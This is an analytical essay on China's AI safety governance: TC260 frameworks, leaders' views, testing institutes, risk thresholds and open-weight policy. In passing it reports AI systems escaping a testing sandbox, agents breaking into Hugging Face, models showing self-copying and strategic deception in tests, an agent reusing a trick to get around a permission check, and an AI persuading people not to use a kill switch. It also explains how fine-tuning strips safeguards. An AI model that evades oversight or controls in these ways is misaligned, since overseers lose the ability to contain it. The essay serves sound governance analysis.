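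A regulatory sandbox is different from a technical sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which developers test a model. The drafters use the same word for both, but they want more tolerance in regulatory sandboxes and better isolation in technical ones. A regulatory sandbox is useful for learning about small, reversible mistakes, but it is a poor way to learn about a model that might escape its test environment, because the agreed limits would no longer contain the damage if it did.

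### From advice to duties

Companies can legally ignore the framework. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the first version as "enacted", but neither it nor its successors created penalties. Wen responds, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can judge companies against the framework and that companies that follow it will earn their customers' trust. Both incentives are weak for frontier AI risk, because customers can't see whether a laboratory has a reliable way to stop its models, and regulators still need legal grounds to enter the laboratory.

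Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its AI Safety Governance Framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would with its voluntary framework of 2023. They had some evidence. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards on labelling AI content followed within the year, including the mandatory GB 45438-2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

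| Concern in the framework | What followed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable AI content | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025 | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | Measures on AI companions, in force since July 2026 | Yes |
| Risk grading | Work on a formal standard from September 2025 | Not at the drafting stage |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Guidelines of May 2026 | No |
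| Very capable models | No registration based on capability | No |

Even the apparent successes may not be due to the framework. Chatbot and deepfake companies had to label AI content from January 2023, well before the first framework, so TC260 was adding detail to an existing duty. The timing makes a stronger case for the companion measures, since version 2.0 raised the issue of emotional dependence in September 2025 and the CAC published its draft measures three months later. But Chinese officials had also read about the lawsuits against Character.ai, and they might have written the same measures without any framework.

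The last row of the table is the most relevant to frontier AI risk. In 2024 TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold. Such a rule would cover powerful models whether or not the public could use them. Two years later, the filing system still had no such threshold, and TC260 had dropped its earlier advice about deceptive and self-copying AI from the standard for chatbots.

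The two binding successes concern harms that ordinary people already suffer and that inspectors can check for in a finished product. Rules on loss of control or weapons would need new tests, and probably new legal powers over unreleased models. Officials admit that even simpler tests are missing. 央广网 reported in September 2026 that Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre had told state television that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

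## Engineers in the leadership

Binding rules on dangerous models would probably need the backing of the Party's leaders. Some foreign observers are hopeful about these leaders because many of them trained as engineers. The best known of these observers is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and now warns that AI may take control from people.

### Hinton's claim

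In an October 2025 interview with the American comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton described talking to a member of the Politburo on a recent trip to China. The member spoke good English and had done a postdoc in engineering at Imperial College London. "A lot of the Chinese leadership are engineers", Hinton said, and "they understand this stuff much better than a bunch of lawyers". The trip made him more optimistic about the danger that AI itself might become a bad actor. He said Chinese leaders "understand that risk in a way American politicians don't".

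Chang and Hsiao, in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, summarise a Financial Times interview in which Hinton praised Chinese officials' engineering backgrounds and mentioned invitations to Shanghai to discuss the dangers of AI. Hinton also said in December 2025 that China's leaders were likely to understand the existential threat from AI "because a lot of the leadership are engineers", according to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

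Hinton did not name the Politburo member. Chen Jining, then the Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen is an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College, so he fits Hinton's description, but identifying him as the Politburo member is only an inference. In the city's short account, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for Shanghai and hopes to steer it in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. The account does not mention machines taking over, which Hinton remembers discussing with the Politburo member.

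One conversation is weak evidence about the Politburo's 24 members. The official was hosting a famous guest and had good reasons to agree with him, and someone with a British postdoc is hardly typical of the group. Dong (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that policymakers from several countries "nodded gravely" at Hinton's speech in Shanghai that July. Dong thinks this apparent consensus hides a paradox, since experts have identified shared risks at one conference after another.

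### How many are engineers

Hinton's claim that a lot of China's leaders are engineers is fair, though engineers are a minority. Of the 24 people who took seats in the Politburo in October 2022, nine have a first degree in engineering: Xi Jinping, Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang, Chen Jining, Li Ganjie, Liu Guozhong, Ma Xingrui, Yuan Jiajun and Zhang Guoqing. Yin Li, a medical doctor, would be the tenth if medicine counts as a technical field. Counting only people who worked in a technical field for years would exclude Xi and Li Qiang, who went into political work soon after university. Xi also has a doctorate in law, with a thesis on rural markets.

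Engineers used to be far more dominant. In the Politburo's Standing Committee, their number fell sharply after 2007 and has only partly recovered.

| Standing Committee of | Members | With a first degree in engineering or geology |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |

The three engineers on the current committee are Xi, Li Qiang and Ding. Their fields, like those of most other officials who matter for AI, are far from machine learning.

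| Official | Training | Work that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chemical engineering, later law | Leads the Party and the state |
| Li Qiang | Agricultural mechanisation | Premier, in charge of the State Council |
| Ding Xuexiang | Metal forging | Vice premier whose duties include science and technology |
| Cai Qi | Political education, later economics | Reportedly took over the commission above the CAC in 2023 |
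| Chen Jining | Environmental engineering | Ran Shanghai, the host of the World AI Conference, until November 2026 |
| Yin Hejun | Electronics | Became science minister in October 2023 |

Cai is the awkward case for Hinton's theory, since the leader who reportedly oversees the main AI regulator isn't an engineer.

Li Ganjie trained as a nuclear engineer and ran China's nuclear safety regulator, which decides whether a reactor is safe enough to operate. This is probably the closest experience anyone in the Politburo has to licensing dangerous AI models. But in 2025 the Party put Li in charge of its United Front Work Department, which handles relations with groups outside the Party.

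Chen Jining's career may be over. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen for suspected severe violations of discipline and laws, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). They gave no details, and nothing connects the case to AI. Chen is the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to come under investigation, according to a summary accompanying Lin's *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (2026). Zhang Guoqing, another of the nine engineers, will now run Shanghai while remaining a vice premier, according to CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026). Zhang used to head a state arms manufacturer. If Chen was the leader who impressed Hinton, Zhang might well not share Chen's grasp of the subject.

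### What leaders have said and decided

The highest-ranking decision on AI safety is one clause in a very long document from July 2024, in which the Party's Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. The committee was holding its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy for years ahead. The clause is in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity, which suggests that the leaders had physical and technical dangers in mind as well as content. But the committee again used the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and did not specify which AI systems should be supervised or by whom.

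At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding compared AI to a car, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, cites the speech in its collection of statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The comparison makes safety a condition for speed, which fits the official formula on development and security, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down if safety measures don't work.

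Three months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. According to the state media summary, available in English as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, Xi emphasized self-reliance, superiority in AI, better domestic chips and software, and the use of AI in scientific research. He also spoke of risks and called for new laws, regulations, and systems to monitor the technology. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* points out that the session followed the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than two years of American-led chip controls, and came amid heavy economic pressure. Any government would have had reasons to talk about AI in these circumstances, whatever its leaders had studied.

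The leaders' warnings have since become more specific. Xi raised the dangers of future technologies in general at another study session in January 2026. His Shanghai speech that July included his first known mention of loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that state security minister Chen Yixin warned about Anthropic's Mythos in an article of 13 September 2026 and listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen thinks hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). These are mostly a security chief's worries about enemies, which is a different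 problem from a model escaping from its own developer.

Two months later, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, addressed that other problem, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

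### How scientists reach the leaders

These leaders probably did not work out the dangers of AI for themselves. They depend on briefings, of which the study session is the most formal kind. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes these sessions as regular two-hour meetings on a subject that Xi considers a priority. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, led the session, and Xi gave the concluding remarks. The fullest public account, a state media report, mainly covers Xi's remarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng discussed loss of control, or for how long.

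Chinese leaders also get advice from academics year-round. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas in China who often advise senior Party leaders. Academicians, the members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, have particular prestige, and the academies send policy advice to the government.

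Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is one of these academicians and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He has called the risks of AI existential. In June 2024 Xi wrote Yao a letter praising his two decades of teaching and research in China and encouraging him to train more talented people. Some foreign observers took the letter as a sign that Xi listened to scientists who worry about AI, but it is weak evidence of this because the published text does not discuss the dangers of AI. The letter does make officials more likely to listen to Yao, since few would ignore a scientist whom Xi had publicly honoured.

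Expert committees are another channel. In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor. Its members included Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee published eight principles for AI that year, including that AI should be controllable, and wrote the 2021 code of ethics. Xue, whose background is in engineering and public policy, is also a counsellor of the State Council and frequently advises the government, according to ChinaTalk.

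Xue and Zeng are open about their fears. When the American senator Bernie Sanders invited them to a discussion, the host asked whether Hinton exaggerated when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Zeng sided with those who warn of the danger. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he said that there is so far no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough and no practical way to do it, and that he and Xue had both supported a public statement calling for work on it to stop.

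Other scientists use their access to urge faster AI development. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States and joined the country's top political advisory body in 2023. There he proposed that China treat AI with the same strategic urgency as a nuclear weapons programme, according to The Guardian. Entrepreneurs have access too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after his company's breakthrough in January 2025.

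Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist and former university president, was a vice minister of science when he led China's delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In a speech that summer, he suggested that ChatGPT would start a "new industrial revolution" and change labour, production and business models, according to news coverage translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu knew far more about computing than any Politburo member, but the remarks highlighted in the coverage were about the economy.

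Scientific advice seems to have had some effect. Singer and colleagues think that Xi's speech on AI in spring 2025 may reflect the influence of Yao, Xue and others who worry about catastrophic risks. They also find that the leaders' immediate priority is growth. Leaders can find academicians to explain either the dangers of AI or its opportunities, depending on which they want to hear about.

### What an engineering degree explains

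An engineering degree could plausibly help. Someone who has studied technical subjects may find a briefing on AI less intimidating, and may more readily accept that a machine can fail in ways its designers never intended. People who have worked on rockets or nuclear power should be especially ready to accept this.

But developers of modern AI know less in advance about what they are building than most engineers do. An engineer who designs a forging press chooses each part and can explain what it does. The developers of a language model choose a training method and a large collection of data, then have to test the result to find out what it can do. Xi finished his chemical engineering course in 1979, decades before anyone built such a model. His training could even mislead him if it taught him to expect that the people who build a machine can always explain how it works.

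Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. The current Politburo took office five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the recovery in the number of engineers coincided with the boom in AI. What the leaders say about AI has changed a great deal since then. Xi already had his engineering degree in 2018, when the Politburo held its earlier study session on AI, but he is not known to have mentioned AI loss of control until 2026. More capable models, alarming incidents and persistent advisers explain this change much better than the leaders' degrees do.

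Hinton's own examples also weaken his case. In the interview with Stewart, he said that European leaders understand the threat of an AI takeover and that Sanders was "getting the idea". But Sanders studied political science, and few European heads of government are engineers. In September 2026 the investor Kevin Xu told AFP that China and the United States had "more similarities than differences" on AI safety (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). If so, there is less of a difference for a theory about engineers and lawyers to explain.

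Dan Wang, a Canadian writer on Chinese technology, made that contrast famous in *Breakneck* (2025). He calls China an engineering state, whose leaders build quickly, and the United States a lawyerly society, where lawyers are good at blocking things. Wang's examples count against Hinton's view, although the contrast is often taken to support it. In his account, the engineering state also treats society as something to engineer. One of his main cases is the one-child policy, which a missile scientist, Song Jian, helped to justify with mathematical population forecasts. Song had the technical ability, but he doubted his model too little, and few people were in a position to stop him. Wang's account suggests that engineers would build AI quickly and be confident that they could control it.

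Another reason for caution is that an engineering degree is better evidence of when and how these leaders rose than of how they think. In *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), the sociologist Joel Andreas traces how Tsinghua trained students for technical work and political leadership at the same time. For an ambitious young Communist of that generation, engineering was a normal route into the elite, much as law is in the United States. Xi got his place at Tsinghua during the Cultural Revolution, when universities chose students by political recommendation instead of an entrance examination.

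Regime security explains more of what the leaders have done. A party that tries to control every important organisation in the country would dislike a powerful technology that nobody controls, whatever its leaders had studied. It would also probably regulate political content first and worry about foreign models before its own, and Chinese officials have proceeded in roughly that order. Chen Yixin's article fits this explanation well. The *Qiushi* article fits it less well because it is about the survival of humanity, though an AI that escaped human control would also be outside the Party's control.

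Hinton has offered a different explanation, based on jobs. In a BBC interview in January 2026, he said that Chinese leaders worry about people who may lose their work to AI because "they're their responsibility", according to Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026). This is close to the regime-security explanation, because mass unemployment would threaten social order, and it doesn't require leaders to have engineering degrees either. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* combines two explanations when he attributes China's caution to "a country run by engineers with a living memory of revolutions". The memory of revolutions may well matter more than the engineering background.

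It is hard to tell what any individual official believes, because repeating Xi's line on AI carries no risk and contradicting it may end a career. Shanghai's other leaders pledged loyalty to Beijing within a day of the investigation of Chen Jining becoming public, according to AsiaOne's *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). Statements that follow a speech by Xi are therefore weak evidence of personal understanding. Ding's remark about brakes is somewhat better evidence, because he made it a year and a half before Xi is known to have mentioned AI loss of control. But a Standing Committee member doesn't improvise policy at Davos, and Ding's staff could have taken the idea from TC260's first framework.

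Officials' incentives also favour growth. Local leaders compete to attract AI companies, and Chen's first message to Hinton and the other experts was that AI was a strategic priority for the city. An official who delayed a popular product and so prevented a disaster would get little credit, because nobody would see what had been avoided.

An engineering background probably makes Chinese leaders easier to brief, and it may have helped Hinton's host follow his argument. But following the argument doesn't mean accepting Hinton's conclusion. He told Zhao to "forget kill switches", because an AI much smarter than people could persuade the person in charge not to use one, and he called the idea of humans as the boss of such a system hopeless. Xi, by contrast, wants AI always to remain under human control, and TC260 recommends circuit breakers and one-click shutdown. CNA describes Chinese policymakers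 as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. That view is natural for an engineer, but Hinton thinks it is wrong for the most capable systems.

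## Safety institutes and AI developers

Chinese research institutes have the skills to test AI models for dangerous abilities. As far as outsiders can tell, no institute has the legal power to demand a company's model before its release, and developers have published little about what they test for.

### A network instead of an institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese scientists said they wanted one too at the June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded their own institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national one, but the government announced nothing for months.

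The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between rival institutions. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Two bodies under the industry ministry, MIIT, are also members. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models. The other promotes industrial development and had little to do with AI before, so Singer and colleagues suspect it was included to advocate for growth.

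Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes and wrote that it had government support. It isn't clear what that support consists of. Safety comes before development in CnAISDA's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests companies' models. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. It did not test models and has no known power to make companies hand them over. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad, and that any effect at home will probably come from the extra influence it gives its members.

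At the launch, the organisers shared a document that calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Curbing their spread is hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, but Fu defended open-source AI that same month. She conceded that open-source AI may be easier to misuse, but argued that its transparency helps people find problems.

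CnAISDA's most visible recent activity was a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that more than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Andrew Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety. Individual members had done this serious technical work themselves, and the organisers' account mentions no joint tests.

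### Who tests what

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects four experts' impressions of the conference. One of them, Paul Triolo, thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology over several overlapping bodies, as it has with semiconductors, and he sees the same pattern in AI safety.

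| Institution | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical tests of frontier models |
| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | International evaluation standards and cooperation |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi | Classifying frontier risks and building tests for them |
| CAICT | A safety benchmark from a body close to MIIT |
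| TC260 | National standards |
| Concordia AI | Risk frameworks and independent monitoring |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest of these technically, because it trains large models itself. Its engineers know how to examine a model's internal activity, compare versions saved during training, and detect when a model has already seen the test questions. They also run OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks for Chinese and foreign models.

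But the laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would evaluate. It does commercial work and receives government support. Triolo finds little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. China's open-weight releases partly solve the access problem, since the laboratory can download those models and examine them as closely as it likes, but only once they are available to everyone.

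In Beijing, Zeng's institute has concentrated on deciding which dangers to test for. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents its test suite, and according to Triolo, the institute's research extends to autonomous agents, robots, AI in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. CAICT moved in the same direction in February 2026 with version 2.0 of its benchmark. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the benchmark had covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications, and the new version pays much more attention to frontier risks. CAICT's move may matter more in the long run, because MIIT could adopt its own think tank's tests more easily than a university's.

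The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes measuring AI safety as a relatively immature science, both in China and abroad. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Zeng co-led the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It found most countries better prepared in their institutions than in testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what a deployed system may do.

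Qiao and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report, but it doesn't represent any institution's position, so none of these companies has promised to follow its advice.

### Yellow lines and red lines

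The most detailed Chinese scheme for acting on such tests is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 and revised in July 2026. It is voluntary, as is TC260's separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 sets limits for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

In this scheme, a red line marks an outcome deemed unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching a red line. Developers test a model, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and put the model in one of three zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai, adapts the scheme to open-weight models. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, is the Beijing developer of the GLM models.

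| Zone | Model that stays on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Release the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Check who the customers are, filter requests and answers, supervise use | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; if the weights are already out, rely on others to limit the harm |

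Suppose a company finds before launch that its new model can break into a simulated office network without help, which crosses the yellow line for cyberattacks. The engineers consider where people will use the model, who might abuse it, and what it can do without its safeguards. If customers will reach it only through the company's servers, the engineers can verify each customer's identity, block suspicious requests and close attackers' accounts. They then reassess the risk and release the model if the remaining risk is tolerable.

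None of those measures works once the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues want the yellow zone to start at a lower level of ability for open-weight models. The company would also have to test what a skilled attacker could make the model do by retraining it. If the retrained version crossed a red line, the company would suspend the release. Otherwise, it might first give the model to selected security firms, then offer it over the internet, and publish the weights last or not at all.

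Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, society's resilience, which includes cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. This is reasonable for a product sold in one country, but an open-weight release reaches every country at once. A model that Chinese banks can withstand may still do great damage to hospitals in a country with weaker defences, and Tse and colleagues don't explain whose resilience should count.

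Another weakness is that they omit loss of control from their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Even if open release does not make a model more likely to escape control, it prevents the developer from withdrawing a model that does.

### The laboratory's own tests

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the scheme to recent models. All of them were in the green and yellow zones, and none crossed a red line. The laboratory published an updated edition on 15 February 2026, with new tests in five of the original seven areas.

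| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex scenarios |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Copying itself | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Covered again |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Covered again |
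| Persuasion | Most models yellow | Models that try to persuade other models |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not among the five areas |

The seventh area, collusion between AI systems, is also missing from the 2026 edition.

The researchers use "mis-evolution" to describe what may go wrong when agents expand their own memory and tools. For instance, an agent might save a note after each task on how it succeeded. If it once succeeded by getting around a permission check, it could save that trick and keep using it, even though no engineer had changed the model. A test that starts with a fresh agent every time would miss this.

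The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the most worrying in the 2025 edition, because nearly all leading models now work this way. The gap on biological and chemical risks in 2026 is also unfortunate, because the laboratory had been least sure that models were safe in that area. The five-area edition came out months before the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

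Concordia AI's more recent monitoring report, on the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reports that in August Concordia announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are much more worrying than the laboratory's from a year before, although the two use different measures.

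### What the developers promise and publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that MIIT guides. Among other things, they promised to test their own models for severe risks by attacking them, and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The commitments are voluntary, as China Daily noted in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, and they carry no penalties.

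A few Chinese companies had also made a more specific pledge to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Developers from several countries made this pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu signed there, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the time of the Paris summit.

The follow-through was poor for at least a year. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, compared eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It listed a safety framework for each of the five American companies and for none of the three Chinese ones, although Z.ai had promised one 18 months earlier.

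Z.ai has done the most since then. In August 2026 it withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing the danger of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, it let selected security partners test the model first, then gave other customers access over the internet, and held the weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. The public could download them by 22 October, EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai signed the open-weight framework in November. The framework recommends good practice to the whole industry but doesn't bind Z.ai to any threshold for its next model.

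The other leading developers have taken smaller steps. DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review at the journal *Nature*, which few developers have done. Tse and colleagues conclude from R1 that better reasoning makes a model's harmful answers more useful if people can still trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had restricted their use for cyberattacks by October 2026, and ByteDance had set up a new safety department, according to Wagner and Lindblad. Alibaba contributed to the World Internet Conference report, but this shows only that some of its staff take part in the discussion.

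These steps mostly address cyberattacks, which customers fear and which can quickly embarrass a company. There is much less public evidence that the four developers test whether their models would resist human control or help with biological weapons. They may do more in private, but outsiders can't credit them for unpublished tests.

Foreign evaluators have begun to fill the gap because Chinese models have become so capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Lawfare reported that a joint American and British evaluation found K3 roughly level with the best American models of six months earlier. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software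 flaws. K3 also bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August, according to AsiaOne, so American models are no longer the only ones that get around their restrictions.

### Compliance or computing power

Alvin Wang Graylin, who talked to developers and people close to the regulators in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of its own. Because regulators focus mainly on content, the companies do too, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Developers already considered the existing rules a burden.

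Several of the people Graylin met instead blamed American export controls. They said the controls keep the best chips out of China, leaving companies with so little computing power to spare that they will cut corners on testing. They argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China buy more chips.

AI researchers in China face a shortage of computing power, and nearly every one whom Lawfare's contributors met there complained about it. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and that companies still trained their frontier models largely on foreign chips through partners abroad. Testing can use a lot of computing power, especially when an agent works on a task for days and testers have to repeat the run hundreds of times.

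Still, the chip shortage doesn't explain much. A company needs no chips to write a safety framework, publish a threshold or describe the tests it has run, and the Chinese developers had neglected these steps too. They also find enough computing power for the thousands of test questions that the CAC's filing system requires. There is reason to be a little suspicious of the explanation, because it supports the industry's main request to Washington.

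The compliance explanation fits this evidence better. A company with too few chips will use them first for work that earns money or that the law requires, so it will leave dangerous-capability tests until last unless they are required. But this explanation is incomplete. The American developers wrote their frameworks without being legally required to, partly because some of their founders and staff were worried about the technology. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories tend to describe artificial general intelligence more modestly, as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Developers who think of it this way have less reason to prepare for it to escape human control.

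If the compliance explanation is right, a short Chinese rule requiring the tests would do a great deal for safety, while selling China more chips would do little by itself. Under such a rule, laboratories might find that they really were short of computing power, and the two governments would then have a more honest argument about the shortage.

### The case for open weights

The best recent argument for open weights comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running on a closed model, broke into Hugging Face. The platform's staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 for help working out what the agents had done. AsiaOne reported that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, and Kristy Loke writes in Graylin and colleagues' collection that one of them refused requests for help with cyber defence.

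This makes sense technically, because someone investigating a break-in has to give the model malicious code and ask how it works, as an attacker would. A cautious model can't easily tell the two apart. Defenders can decide what an open-weight model may answer, and can run it on their own machines without sending evidence of the attack to another company.

One incident doesn't prove that open weights favour defenders in general. A closed developer could have solved the same problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted model. But that requires a prior agreement, which small organisations in poorer countries are unlikely to have. Open weights also help researchers study how models work, and let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect.

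### The case against

But attackers get the same freedom. Tse and colleagues, who are sympathetic to open weights, acknowledge that the safeguards hold up badly. Training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training, and an attacker can even prompt the model to write the examples. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but in one set of experiments, researchers restored it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

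Criminals don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and upload the result for thousands of people to download. TC260's remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This holds up better than safeguards do against retraining, but no better when the model can look the material up.

The size of the best models offers some protection against misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect that mostly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest models. But those groups include governments and large criminal gangs, and anyone else may be able to rent the hardware. Smaller models also keep improving, so capabilities that need a roomful of chips today may run on a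 single machine in a few years.

A developer can also argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models well below the frontier. It is weaker for K3, which was ahead of nearly every other downloadable model. And if every company compares its new model only with the last one released, each release will seem to add little risk even as the total risk keeps growing.

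### Limits on foreign access

Chinese officials spent much of 2026 considering whether foreigners should be able to download the country's best models. According to RANE, Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had talked to AI companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a report from later that month that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service.

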